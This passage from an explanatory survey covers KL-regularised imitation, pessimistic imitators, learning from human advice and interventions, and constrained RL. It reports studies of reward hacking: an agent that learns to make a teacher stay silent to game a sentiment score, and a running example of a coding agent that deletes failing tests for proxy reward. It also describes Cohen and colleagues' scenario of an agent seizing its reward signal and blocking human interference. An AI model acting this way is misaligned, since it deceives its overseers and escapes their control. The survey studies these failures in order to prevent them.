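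Real language models misplace probability in a similar way. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) trained models on artificial languages whose true probabilities were known. Even with more training data, the models gave too little probability to rare sequences and too much to others. An imitator may also lack information that the person had. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* gives the example of a model that copies a person's use of a calculator without knowing what the person knows, and so will use it too often or not often enough.

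### What a Bayesian imitator can't rule out

The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, to show that the problem doesn't come from careless training. The imitator starts with many candidate models of the person and a weight for each. Whenever the person acts, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It predicts the person's next action by taking the weighted average of the models' predictions.

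Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, in which the candidates are all the models a computer program can express. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler models start with more weight. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies x.

Suppose an event E happens for the first time. Let U be the function that scores the agent's whole history, such as the sum of its rewards, and let V* be the highest average score the agent can expect from here. The theorem says that for any target v below V*, some policy π scores more than v and satisfies

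KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ Δ bits, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · P(h)) + d

One bit is about 0.69 nats. P(h) is the probability that the Bayesian mixture assigned to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for searching through plans and switching between behaviours, and it doesn't depend on the event or on how long the agent will run. A program that adds up rewards is very short, so K(U) is small. The third term, which is the hardest to interpret, appears because the search needs a threshold for when a policy is good enough, and a threshold slightly below the maximum can be simpler to specify.

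The limit covers all the agent's remaining actions together. If Δ were 30 bits, near-optimal behaviour would diverge from the imitation by at most 20.8 nats. Over a million actions, that is about 0.00002 nats per action, so a penalty that averages over actions would barely increase.

The proof constructs a rival program for every model of the person. In a warehouse that has never had a power cut, for example, the rival copies the model of the operator until the first power cut and then does whatever earns the most reward. It needs at most Δ more bits than the model, so its initial weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the model's. The two make identical predictions until the power cut, so no recording of the operator made before then can change the ratio of their weights.

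When the lights go out, these rivals together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and they all predict the same reward-seeking policy π. For any sequence of actions a, therefore,

π₀(a) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · π(a)

The logarithm of π(a)/π₀(a) is then at most Δ bits, so the KL divergence is also at most Δ bits. The argument doesn't depend on the operator's character. Even if the operator would never seek reward in this way, the imitator has no evidence about what happens after a power cut.

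An agent with a fixed KL budget can also copy the imitation until something new happens, which leaves the whole budget for later. Whether this does harm depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could secure the maximum reward permanently only by taking control of the reward signal and preventing people from interfering. The theorem also requires that the agent can find such a plan.

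### Why more data helps so slowly

More experience for the imitator loosens the bound only by using up simple new events, so that the next one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in an adult's past month with the simplest in a baby's second month of life.

They prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof relies only on counting time steps. Reaching step T is always a new event, and some very large numbers, such as a billion or ten to the power of a thousand, have very short descriptions. So however many steps have passed, there is always a later step whose number is simple for its size.

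However, a simple new event may be very far off, and the result doesn't show that one will occur within a particular robot's working life. The evidence for that comes from practical experience. Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also show that limiting total variation distance works worse than limiting KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a limit of 0.05, an agent can move 5% of its probability onto the highest-scoring action, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of a person who never takes it. In the three-action example, this would cut the true reward from 1.10 to 0.55. A finite KL limit at least rules out anything to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

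The χ² divergence is a more promising alternative. The policy built in the proof can have a χ² divergence as high as 2^Δ − 1, about a billion if Δ is 30, so the theorem doesn't show that a modest χ² limit would fail. But such a limit would still restrict distance from the imitation.

### A teacher that stops talking

To see whether real models behave like this, Cohen and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a dialogue, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 as it was completed, and the agent received the score as its reward. The dialogue ended when it reached 256 tokens.

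Mixtral also served as the reference policy for the teacher. A fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence was hard to tune. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and ignored the penalty, or the penalty kept it from learning anything. The researchers therefore designed a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget for the dialogue, and gradually raised the budget to 10 or 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and silent turns are so short that many fit into one transcript. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more empty turns, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for still more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small to change the spacing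 or guarantee silence, but the agent used nearly all of it to make silence more likely.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the policy named first.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7 | 71.0 |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7 | 96.0 |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3 | 85.7 |

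Doubling the dialogue's length without changing the total divergence budget halved the divergence allowed per token. Yet the share of empty turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. Developers who track only the average divergence per token could therefore miss a complete change in behaviour.

The argument behind the theorem has four steps. An imitator gives some probability to behaviour that people would never show, an optimiser can amplify that behaviour, simple behaviour is especially easy to amplify, and near-optimal policies are simple because a short program can search for them. The silent teacher in the experiment fits the first three steps. The experiment doesn't test the fourth, because silence is simple whether or not it earns much reward. The researchers also didn't stage an unprecedented event or vary the amount of training data.

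The evidence for the first step is indirect. A pattern that an agent always follows within a budget of 10 nats must appear in at least one in 22,000 of the imitation's own dialogues. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that so many real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, but they couldn't check Mixtral's training data. Web pages may contain blank dialogue templates, in which case Mixtral might have predicted its data well and still been a poor model of a teacher.

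### Taking the lowest plausible probability

The proposed repair is to change the imitator. Averaging over models lets an action keep some probability as long as one plausible model allows it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it:

π_α(a|h) = min over plausible models ν of ν(a|h)

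The imitator ranks models by weight and counts a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models and makes the imitator more cautious.

Suppose two equally weighted models of a person remain:

| | A | B | C | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0 |
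| Bayesian average | 0.85 | 0.145 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

An agent can make C certain by diverging 5.3 nats from the average, but no finite divergence from the pessimistic imitator is enough. The lowest probabilities add up to only 0.90, and the imitator asks the person what to do with the remaining 0.10 probability.

The KL bound carries over to the real person in one line. If the person's true policy τ is among the plausible models, the minimum can't exceed it, so π_α(a|h) ≤ τ(a|h) for every action. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, and therefore

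KL(π ‖ π_α) ≥ KL(π ‖ τ)

An agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person, and never does anything the person has zero probability of doing. The true model stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the chance that the true model ever drops out of the set is at most 0.1%.

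This closes the gap between the imitation and the person, but the KL penalty still only weakly discourages harmful actions that people take only on rare occasions.

### How often it asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rare. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, and there are |A| possible actions, then on average

θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + … ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

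Because this infinite series has a finite sum, the probability of asking tends towards zero, but the requests may never stop. If θₜ were 1/√t, its cubes would add up to about 2.6, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and keep asking after that. The bound is also far too loose for planning, since with two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, it is about 5 × 10¹⁹.

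A small simulation was more encouraging. The imitator took over from a travel agent who chose restaurant features for three demanding clients, and it had 531,441 candidate models of the travel agent's choices. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a request from a client, it asked for help an average of 487 times. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. However, the candidates included the true model, as the theory also assumes, and real people are unlikely to match any model in such a set exactly.

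A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post presenting the method, described a case in which each wrong model agrees with the person except on one dangerous decision, and that decision differs from model to model. The imitator would then have to ask the person once for every such model. If a deceptive model takes 100 fewer bits to describe than the true one, there could be 2¹⁰⁰ of these models with at least as much weight as the true one. The method's defenders replied that most wrong models would err early or on the same decisions, so one answer would eliminate many at once. Neither side proved its case, and which side is right depends on how much weight deceptive models have relative to the true one.

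The theorem also covers only an imitator that acts alone. An agent that seeks reward may reach different situations, including ones where the models disagree more. Cohen and colleagues don't prove that its requests would become rare at the same rate.

### What the repair costs

Cohen and colleagues could not test their fix, the pessimistic imitator, because nobody knows how to compute it for a realistic set of models. The method needs every plausible explanation of the data, but standard training produces one network. Several networks could stand in for them, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant explanations. Like ensembles of reward models, the networks might share the same errors.

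Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a related method that works with existing models. It draws an answer from one of k models chosen at random, then compares the probabilities that all k give to that answer. If the designers count on s of the models being safe, the method accepts the answer with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

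After R rejections it gives no answer. Its chance of giving an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are.

In a small test, one of three image sources hid a card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 prompts, and with up to four tries it always produced an image. The test was easy because the other sources gave the coded images almost no probability. With long texts, two safe language models may overlap so little in the answers they are likely to give that the method nearly always abstains, so it suits short, constrained answers better.

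*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies the same kind of plausible set to an action's consequences, and bounds the probability of harm by the highest estimate from any theory in the set.

Refusing to act also causes problems. Disagreement between the models uses up KL budget before the agent has gained anything. In the two-model example, even the nearest complete policy is 0.11 nats from the pessimistic imitator, and if the models had no action in common, every policy would be infinitely far away. The agent then needs a person on hand. That can work for a coding agent, which can wait for a reply, but a car on a motorway can't safely do nothing while it waits.

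Even a perfect version would limit what the agent could achieve. Cohen and colleagues expect somewhat superhuman performance, since the agent can pick the best of what people might do and do it consistently. But they accept that the limit could exclude more radical improvements. In a forum discussion of the paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter gave the example of a cure for malaria, which people could confidently reward without recognising any of the steps behind it. The pessimistic imitator would forbid those steps or ask about them, and the person might not know the answer.

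## What does an agent gain from advice on which action to take?

The pessimistic imitator asks a person what to do when its models of that person make different predictions. Other agents have a policy of their own and use advice to correct it, which can save much trial and error. The benefit depends largely on when the advice arrives. Najar and Chetouani distinguish guidance, which concerns the next action, from feedback, which concerns an action already taken. People can give feedback simply by reacting to what they see, but feedback comes too late to prevent the mistake.

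### Feedback as evidence about the best action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat a trainer's "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. Their algorithm, Advise, needs one number to describe the trainer. This is the consistency C (unrelated to action C in the three-action example), the probability that a label is correct. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action in a given situation. Starting from even odds, the probability that the action is a good choice is

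C^Δ / ( C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ )

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 3, this is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.985. Each additional "right" label multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), which is 4 here, so three labels multiply them by 64. A trainer who is right only 55% of the time would need to give about 21 more "right" labels than "wrong" ones to have the same effect. At C = 0.5 the labels carry no information.

The agent also learns from the ordinary reward. It keeps a probability distribution over each action's value, which lets it estimate how likely each action is to be the best. Advise multiplies this policy, π_R, by the policy inferred from feedback, π_F, and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

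π(a|s) ∝ π_R(a|s) · π_F(a|s)

Suppose a robot's experience suggests that turning left at a junction is best with probability 0.2 and turning right with probability 0.8. The trainer has approved left turns three times, which puts the probabilities based on feedback alone at 0.985 for left and 0.015 for right. Multiplying the two estimates gives 0.2 × 0.985 = 0.197 for left and 0.8 × 0.015 = 0.012 for right, so the robot now turns left 94% of the time. If later rewards show that the right turn is much better, the probabilities from experience will shift and can outweigh the trainer's approvals.

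Labels never enter the reward, so praise can't create a loop like the one that kept Fido walking in circles. Griffith and colleagues saw such loops in agents that received the same feedback as extra reward. In the game Frogger, these agents could circle forever when feedback was sparse or unreliable, unless each label changed the reward very little.

### When the trainer is wrong or silent

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated trainer, so they could control how often it gave feedback and how often the feedback was right. The table shows the gain in total reward over 300 games compared with an agent that had no trainer, as a share of the maximum possible.

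| Actions labelled | Labels correct | Advise, Pac-Man | Advise, Frogger | Feedback as reward, Pac-Man | Feedback as reward, Frogger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Half | 80% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| All | 55% | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| A tenth | 100% | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.47 | 0.00 |

Feedback on every action that was barely better than chance helped the agent more than perfect feedback on a tenth of its actions. Unreliable labels can be useful if the agent keeps returning to the same situations, as it does on a tiny board, because it collects many labels for each one. An agent that rarely sees the same situation twice would benefit less from them.

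Advise also needs an estimate of how consistently the trainer gives correct feedback (C). When the true consistency was 0.8 and the agent assumed 0.55, it learned barely faster than without feedback. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating consistency can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare. With C = 1 in the formula, a single mistaken "wrong" gives an action a probability of zero, so the agent never takes it again and the trainer has no occasion to correct the label.

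Agents learned more from human labels than from simulated ones. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, had 26 people judge recorded Pac-Man moves and gave their labels to learning agents. On one board, agents averaged 462 points with human labels, 444 with labels from a simulated teacher and 426 with none. On a second board, the averages were 413, 372 and 354. The simulated teacher used one winning strategy and marked other winning moves as wrong, whereas people accepted several good strategies.

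The human trainers stayed silent about 30% of the time, so the agent needed a way to interpret silence. Cederborg and colleagues told half the participants that the agent would take silence as approval, and the other half that it would take silence as criticism. Labels from the first group earned the agent fewer points (447 and 371) than labels from the second (459 and 410) or labels that people gave without any instruction about silence. With 13 people in each group, this is modest evidence, but it suggests that designers shouldn't assume silence means approval.

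An agent can also estimate a trainer's reliability as it learns. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends Advise to several trainers, estimating their reliability by comparing their labels with one another and with the agent's experience. The agent can then learn even from a trainer who is usually wrong, by reversing the advice. In the paper's Pac-Man tests, agents that assumed a consistency of 0.8 did poorly when the trainer's true consistency was much lower, while agents that estimated the consistency did well throughout. Agents that assumed 0.8 did best when that was the true value.

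All these experiments assume that the reward is correct. Cederborg and colleagues point out that their agents would eventually have learned the boards without help, so the advice only made them learn faster. Griffith and colleagues also leave aside late feedback, which an algorithm may attach to the wrong action.

### Advice in the situations that the learner reaches

An agent that imitates recorded demonstrations has a different problem. Its own mistakes take it into situations that the expert never reached and the recordings don't cover. Suppose a robot errs on average once in a thousand steps until its first mistake, then gets every later step wrong. It averages 4.9 mistakes over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the number of mistakes. If the robot could recover after each mistake, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

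*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposes the algorithm DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to teach the robot how to recover. DAgger first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. It then lets that policy act, and the expert labels each situation the policy reaches with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and repeats the process. Unlike Advise, it uses no reward, so the agent learns only from the advice.

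Let ε be how often the learner disagrees with the expert, and T the number of steps in the task. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the guarantees are

Cloning, with ε measured where the expert goes: extra cost ≤ T²ε

DAgger, with ε measured where the learner goes: extra cost ≤ uTε, plus a constant

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. The second bound comes from replacing the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each replacement changes the total cost only if the two disagree, and then it adds at most u, so T replacements add at most uTε. The constant allows for a finite number of training rounds.

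DAgger's advantage therefore depends on mistakes being recoverable. If an expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than cloning's.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart could fall off a floating track. More laps of ordinary human driving did not improve the cloned driver, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about a lap of data in each, the kart never fell. In Super Mario Bros., where a planning program acted as the expert, the cloned player kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings contained no examples of getting unstuck.

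*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) varied the source and number of labels separately when training a robot to retrieve objects from piles. A policy trained on 26,373 labels from the teacher's own attempts scored 66.7% on 511 test scenes. Training on the same number of labels from situations the learner had reached raised the score to 87.8%. With 111,555 labels from the teacher's attempts, the policy scored only 78.8%, while three rounds of DAgger with that many labels reached 90.7%.

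Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the gap between T² and T is not fundamental. They analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by −ln of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner uses one network for every step and could in principle match the expert exactly. The number of demonstrations that cloning needs then grows only in proportion to T, even if mistakes are unrecoverable. Without further assumptions, no method of asking the expert during training can improve on this in the worst case.

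Foster and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the experiments. The kart's linear controller probably couldn't reproduce a human driver exactly, and a worst-case limit still allows large gains on particular tasks. They expect that interactive advice often helps in practice, and argue that current theory is too coarse to explain when. The T² bound therefore shows how badly a cloned policy can fail, but it is a poor predictor of actual performance.

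### Learning from the decision to intervene

Labelling every situation the learner reaches is tedious, and unnatural for fast tasks such as driving. A common alternative, HG-DAgger, lets the expert watch and take over when things go wrong. The agent then imitates the corrections. This works only as well as the corrections themselves, and people are often better at spotting a mistake than at fixing it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Imitation would teach the car to brake hard at the last moment, although it should have slowed down much earlier.

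RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) uses the person's decision to step in as its training signal. The action just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, every other action gets 0, and ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total. The penalty also counts against earlier actions that led to the intervention. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action ten steps earlier still receives 0.90 of the penalty, so the car can learn to slow down in time. This puts the intervention in the critic role, which also gives the agent a reason to avoid being corrected.

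Luo and colleagues compared the methods on simulated robots, with experts of varying skill. A score of 100 matches a good reference policy.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF, interventions at bad actions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
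| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With a poor expert and well-timed interventions, RLIF far outperformed both the expert and HG-DAgger on all three tasks. With random interventions, it far outperformed both only on the hopping task. RLIF's simulated expert chose its corrections with one policy but decided when to step in with a separate value function, which could be much better than the policy. HG-DAgger's expert stepped in whenever its own action differed enough from the agent's. The comparison therefore partly measures the benefit of a supervisor with excellent judgement. When Luo and colleagues made the value function less accurate, RLIF's performance fell.

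Their theory leads to the same conclusion. Let V* be the best achievable return, V_exp the return of the expert's own policy, and V_ref the return of the policy behind the expert's judgement. The shortfall from V* is at most

HG-DAgger and similar methods: (V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

RLIF: the smaller of (V* − V_exp) and (V* − V_ref), plus δε/(1 − γ)

Here δ is how much worse the agent's action must be than the expert's before the expert steps in, and ε is how often the agent's actions differ from those of the two policies. RLIF has the better guarantee when the expert judges actions better than they perform them. The bound assumes the expert would never intervene against their own policy, but a self-critical one might well do so.

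The method also worked with a real person supervising a robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance, and it succeeded every time after six rounds and about 20 minutes of training. After seven rounds it could unfold a cloth 95% of the time. These results show that human interventions can provide enough information to learn such tasks. Luo and colleagues did not test the argument made in the late-braking example.

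### Spending a limited number of questions

Because expert time is scarce, much recent work aims to get more from each piece of advice. The simplest way is to stop collecting advice early. In the object-retrieval experiment, the first round of DAgger raised the score from 66.7% to 87.1%, while the next two rounds added only 3.6 points and required another 54,000 labels.

A second saving comes from asking for more informative advice. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) uses directions such as "more to the left", which tell the agent how to improve an action without requiring the trainer to know the best one. A network learns to predict these directions and then replaces the trainer. In every second practice episode, the network repeatedly adjusts the agent's proposed action until the changes become small. In a billiards simulation, 500 to 1,000 directions cut the training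 time by about a third. Simple approval or disapproval needed five times as many labels for the same speed-up.

In a navigation task with a four-legged robot, 350 to 500 directions were enough, while training with approval labels again took almost ten times as many. Training with demonstrations took only 50 to 100 labels, probably because walking roughly towards the goal is an easy strategy to copy. An automated trainer supplied the labels in these comparisons, so the label counts don't measure how much effort each label would take a person.

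Most methods for asking fewer questions focus on when to ask. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishes systems in which the person decides to take over from those in which the robot requests help. ThriftyDAgger, a system in which the robot requests help, asks in novel situations, where several versions of its policy disagree, and in risky ones, where it estimates a low chance of finishing the task. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead directly measures how far a situation is from those in the data. It argues that methods based on prediction errors can mistake random variation in the robot's observations for novelty and keep asking about familiar situations.

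Requests can also come too often for a person to answer well. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, so experts struggle to give useful corrections. Letting the expert decide when to take over avoids this, but then the expert has to keep watching.

Erskine and colleagues let the agent choose its questions after each episode. The agent computes p, the probability that an action it took was the best of the N available, using both its experience and past feedback. It rescales p so that a pure guess (p = 1/N) becomes one half:

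p′ = p / ( p + (1 − p)/(N − 1) )

uncertainty = −p′ log₂ p′ − (1 − p′) log₂(1 − p′)

The uncertainty is 1 for a pure guess and approaches 0 as the agent becomes sure whether the action was best. The agent asks about the actions with the highest uncertainty. Erskine and colleagues tested this on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the agent chose insulin doses. Four simulated trainers gave labels that were correct 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The table gives the percentage of time during training that blood glucose stayed in the target range.

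| Simulated patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

Most of the improvement came from having any feedback, and choosing which questions to ask added 5 to 8 points. In simple games, this choice mattered most on maps where every successful route passed through a few narrow gates. When many routes led to the goal, random questions worked about as well, because the agent could be uncertain between several acceptable actions.

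An agent's uncertainty is a poor guide to when it should ask for advice if the teacher doesn't know the answer either. *When and What to Teach* (2026), which studies agents that operate websites, uses past outcomes to estimate whether the teacher could solve the task the agent has just failed. It also selects which steps of the teacher's demonstration to keep, whereas earlier methods for judging demonstration quality accept or reject whole episodes.

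### Asking before an irreversible mistake

Advise and DAgger normally let the agent act first and collect advice afterwards. This is acceptable in a racing game that puts the kart back on the track, but not for a surgical robot. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, study agents that must avoid permanent damage while learning.

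Plaut and colleagues begin with a problem that no agent can solve alone. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which, and it can't go back after trying one. Most theoretical guarantees rule out this problem with the assumption that every mistake is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a mentor to show what the mentor would do in the current situation. The agent sees the answer before it acts, and it learns only from these answers, not from rewards.

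They measure success by regret, the difference between what the mentor and the agent would earn if each ran separately for T steps from the same start:

regret = E[ mentor's total reward ] − E[ agent's total reward ]

The separate runs are important. A common alternative compares the agent's actions with better ones in the situations the agent has reached, but this gives the agent a perfect score once it is in the bad state, because no action there is better than any other.

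The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues describe each situation by n numbers and assume that advice loses value gradually with distance. If the mentor chose an action in situation s′, taking it in situation s is worse than what the mentor would do in s by at most a constant L times the distance between s and s′. They call this assumption local generalisation.

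At each step, an ordinary prediction algorithm guesses the mentor's action. The agent then finds the nearest past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks and does what the mentor says. Otherwise it follows the guess. It also occasionally asks at random, which gives the prediction algorithm new data.

The main theorem says that both the regret and the number of questions grow at most in proportion to

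T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. The exponent is below 1, so the agent's average loss per step and the share of steps on which it asks both tend to zero. The agent comes to perform about as well as the mentor and needs less and less help.

The proof balances the number of wrong guesses against the risk from acting on each one. With the paper's settings, the prediction algorithm makes roughly T^(1/(2n+2)) wrong guesses. When the agent acts on one, a precedent lies within ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), so the added risk of irreversible damage is at most Lε. Multiplying the two gives a total risk of about L · T^(−1/(2n+2)), which shrinks as T grows. The agent can lose at most T steps of reward in a disaster, so multiplying the total risk by T gives the bound on regret.

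The theorem needs several assumptions besides local generalisation. The agent must observe its situation fully and know a set of policies that includes the mentor's. That set must have a finite VC dimension (a standard measure of how many patterns a set of rules can fit), which makes it simple enough to learn from a limited number of examples. New situations must not concentrate too heavily in any small region, unless the set of policies is limited more strictly. The agent must also measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to recognising anything unfamiliar without error. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this remains a major open problem.

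The agent would also have to ask too many questions to be practical. Ignoring constants, an agent running for a million steps would ask on 3% of them if each situation were described by one number, on 53% if it were described by ten, and on 93% if it were described by a hundred. With ten numbers, the share would fall to 1% only after about 10⁴⁴ steps. The agent starts with no data, so its questions have to cover the whole space of situations. Plaut and colleagues expect that a set of recorded demonstrations would considerably reduce the number of questions.

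The agent also can't do much better than its mentor, who may not be optimal. However, Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can approach the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result assumes a finite number of situations, whereas a robot in the real world never sees exactly the same situation twice.

### Will the agent ask about action C?

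In the three-action example, action C is deleting the tests that the coding agent's program fails. It has a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −10. A good adviser would recommend B, the careful fix, which has a true reward of 2. How much this advice helps depends on how the agent uses it.

Suppose experience with the proxy reward has made the agent 99.9% sure that C is best. If the trainer is right 80% of the time, each "wrong" label in Advise divides the odds that C is best by 4. After four such labels the agent still chooses C 80% of the time, and only after the fifth does it choose C less than half the time. The agent has already deleted the tests when it receives each label, and further experience with the proxy makes it more confident in C again.

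RLIF would ignore the proxy reward and give C a reward of −1 if the supervisor always stepped in. The agent would then avoid C, but it would have no reason to prefer B to A unless the supervisor also interrupted mediocre fixes. If the −1 were added to the proxy reward instead, the agent would still choose C, which would earn 9 against B's 2. The penalty would have to exceed 8 for B to score higher than C.

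Asking first works best, provided the agent does ask. Let f be the share of cases in which an agent about to choose C consults the adviser and takes B instead. Its average true reward is

2f − 10(1 − f) = 12f − 10

To match the reference policy's 1.10, the agent has to ask in at least 92.5% of cases. A rule based on the agent's own uncertainty would make it ask far less often. At 99.9% confidence, the uncertainty that Erskine and colleagues compute for C is about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agent would ask almost any other question first. The agent is confident because the proxy is wrong, and more training on the proxy would make it ask even less.

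The rule from Plaut and colleagues does better because it relies on precedent rather than the agent's confidence. If the mentor has never deleted failing tests in a similar situation, the agent asks. But whether the agent finds a precedent depends on how its records describe the mentor's actions. Programmers often edit test files for good reasons, and an agent that records every edit to a test file as the same action would find many precedents for deleting the tests.

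## When do constraints set by people hold?

An adviser can prevent action C only if the agent asks in time, whereas the training algorithm or a separate program enforces a constraint whether or not the agent asks. In the three-action example, forbidding C leaves A and B, so an agent that maximises the proxy reward takes B every time and earns a true reward of 2, the highest possible. This result requires a constraint that the agent can't break and that covers every action like C.

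### How training enforces a limit

In the standard formal model, a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises its average reward E_π[r] while keeping its average cost E_π[c] at or below a limit d. For tasks with many steps, r and c stand for totals over a whole attempt. Most algorithms use the Lagrangian method, which moves the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = E_π[r] − λ · (E_π[c] − d)

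The multiplier λ is the price of each unit of cost. The policy is trained to maximise L, and after each round the algorithm adjusts the price with step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (E_π[c] − d))

The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

Suppose each use of C counts as 1 toward the limit, the other actions count as 0, the limit d is 0.01 and the step size η is 1. In every round, the agent finds the best policy for the current λ. C is worth 10 − λ and B is worth 2, so the agent takes C until λ passes 8. Each round of C raises λ by 0.99, and after nine rounds the agent switches to B. λ then falls by 0.01 per round until it drops below 8, when the agent takes C for one round and λ rises by 0.99 again. In the long run, the agent takes C in about one round in a hundred, as the limit allows.

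A fixed penalty of 9 would also deter this agent, but only because the designer knew C's proxy reward. If C earned 20, the agent would take C every time despite the penalty, whereas an adjustable multiplier would keep rising past 18. With an adjustable multiplier, designers state how much bad behaviour they will accept, and training sets the size of the penalty. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses fixed multipliers, acknowledges that they only reshape the reward and don't solve a constrained problem.

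In this example, the agent takes C either always or never in any given round, so a developer who stopped training in the wrong round would release a policy that always deletes the tests. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) points out that the method guarantees convergence only for the average over rounds, not for the final policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple problem in which no fixed weighting of the rewards produces the best constrained policy. The paper's solution is to give the policy the current multipliers as an input and keep updating them while the policy acts.

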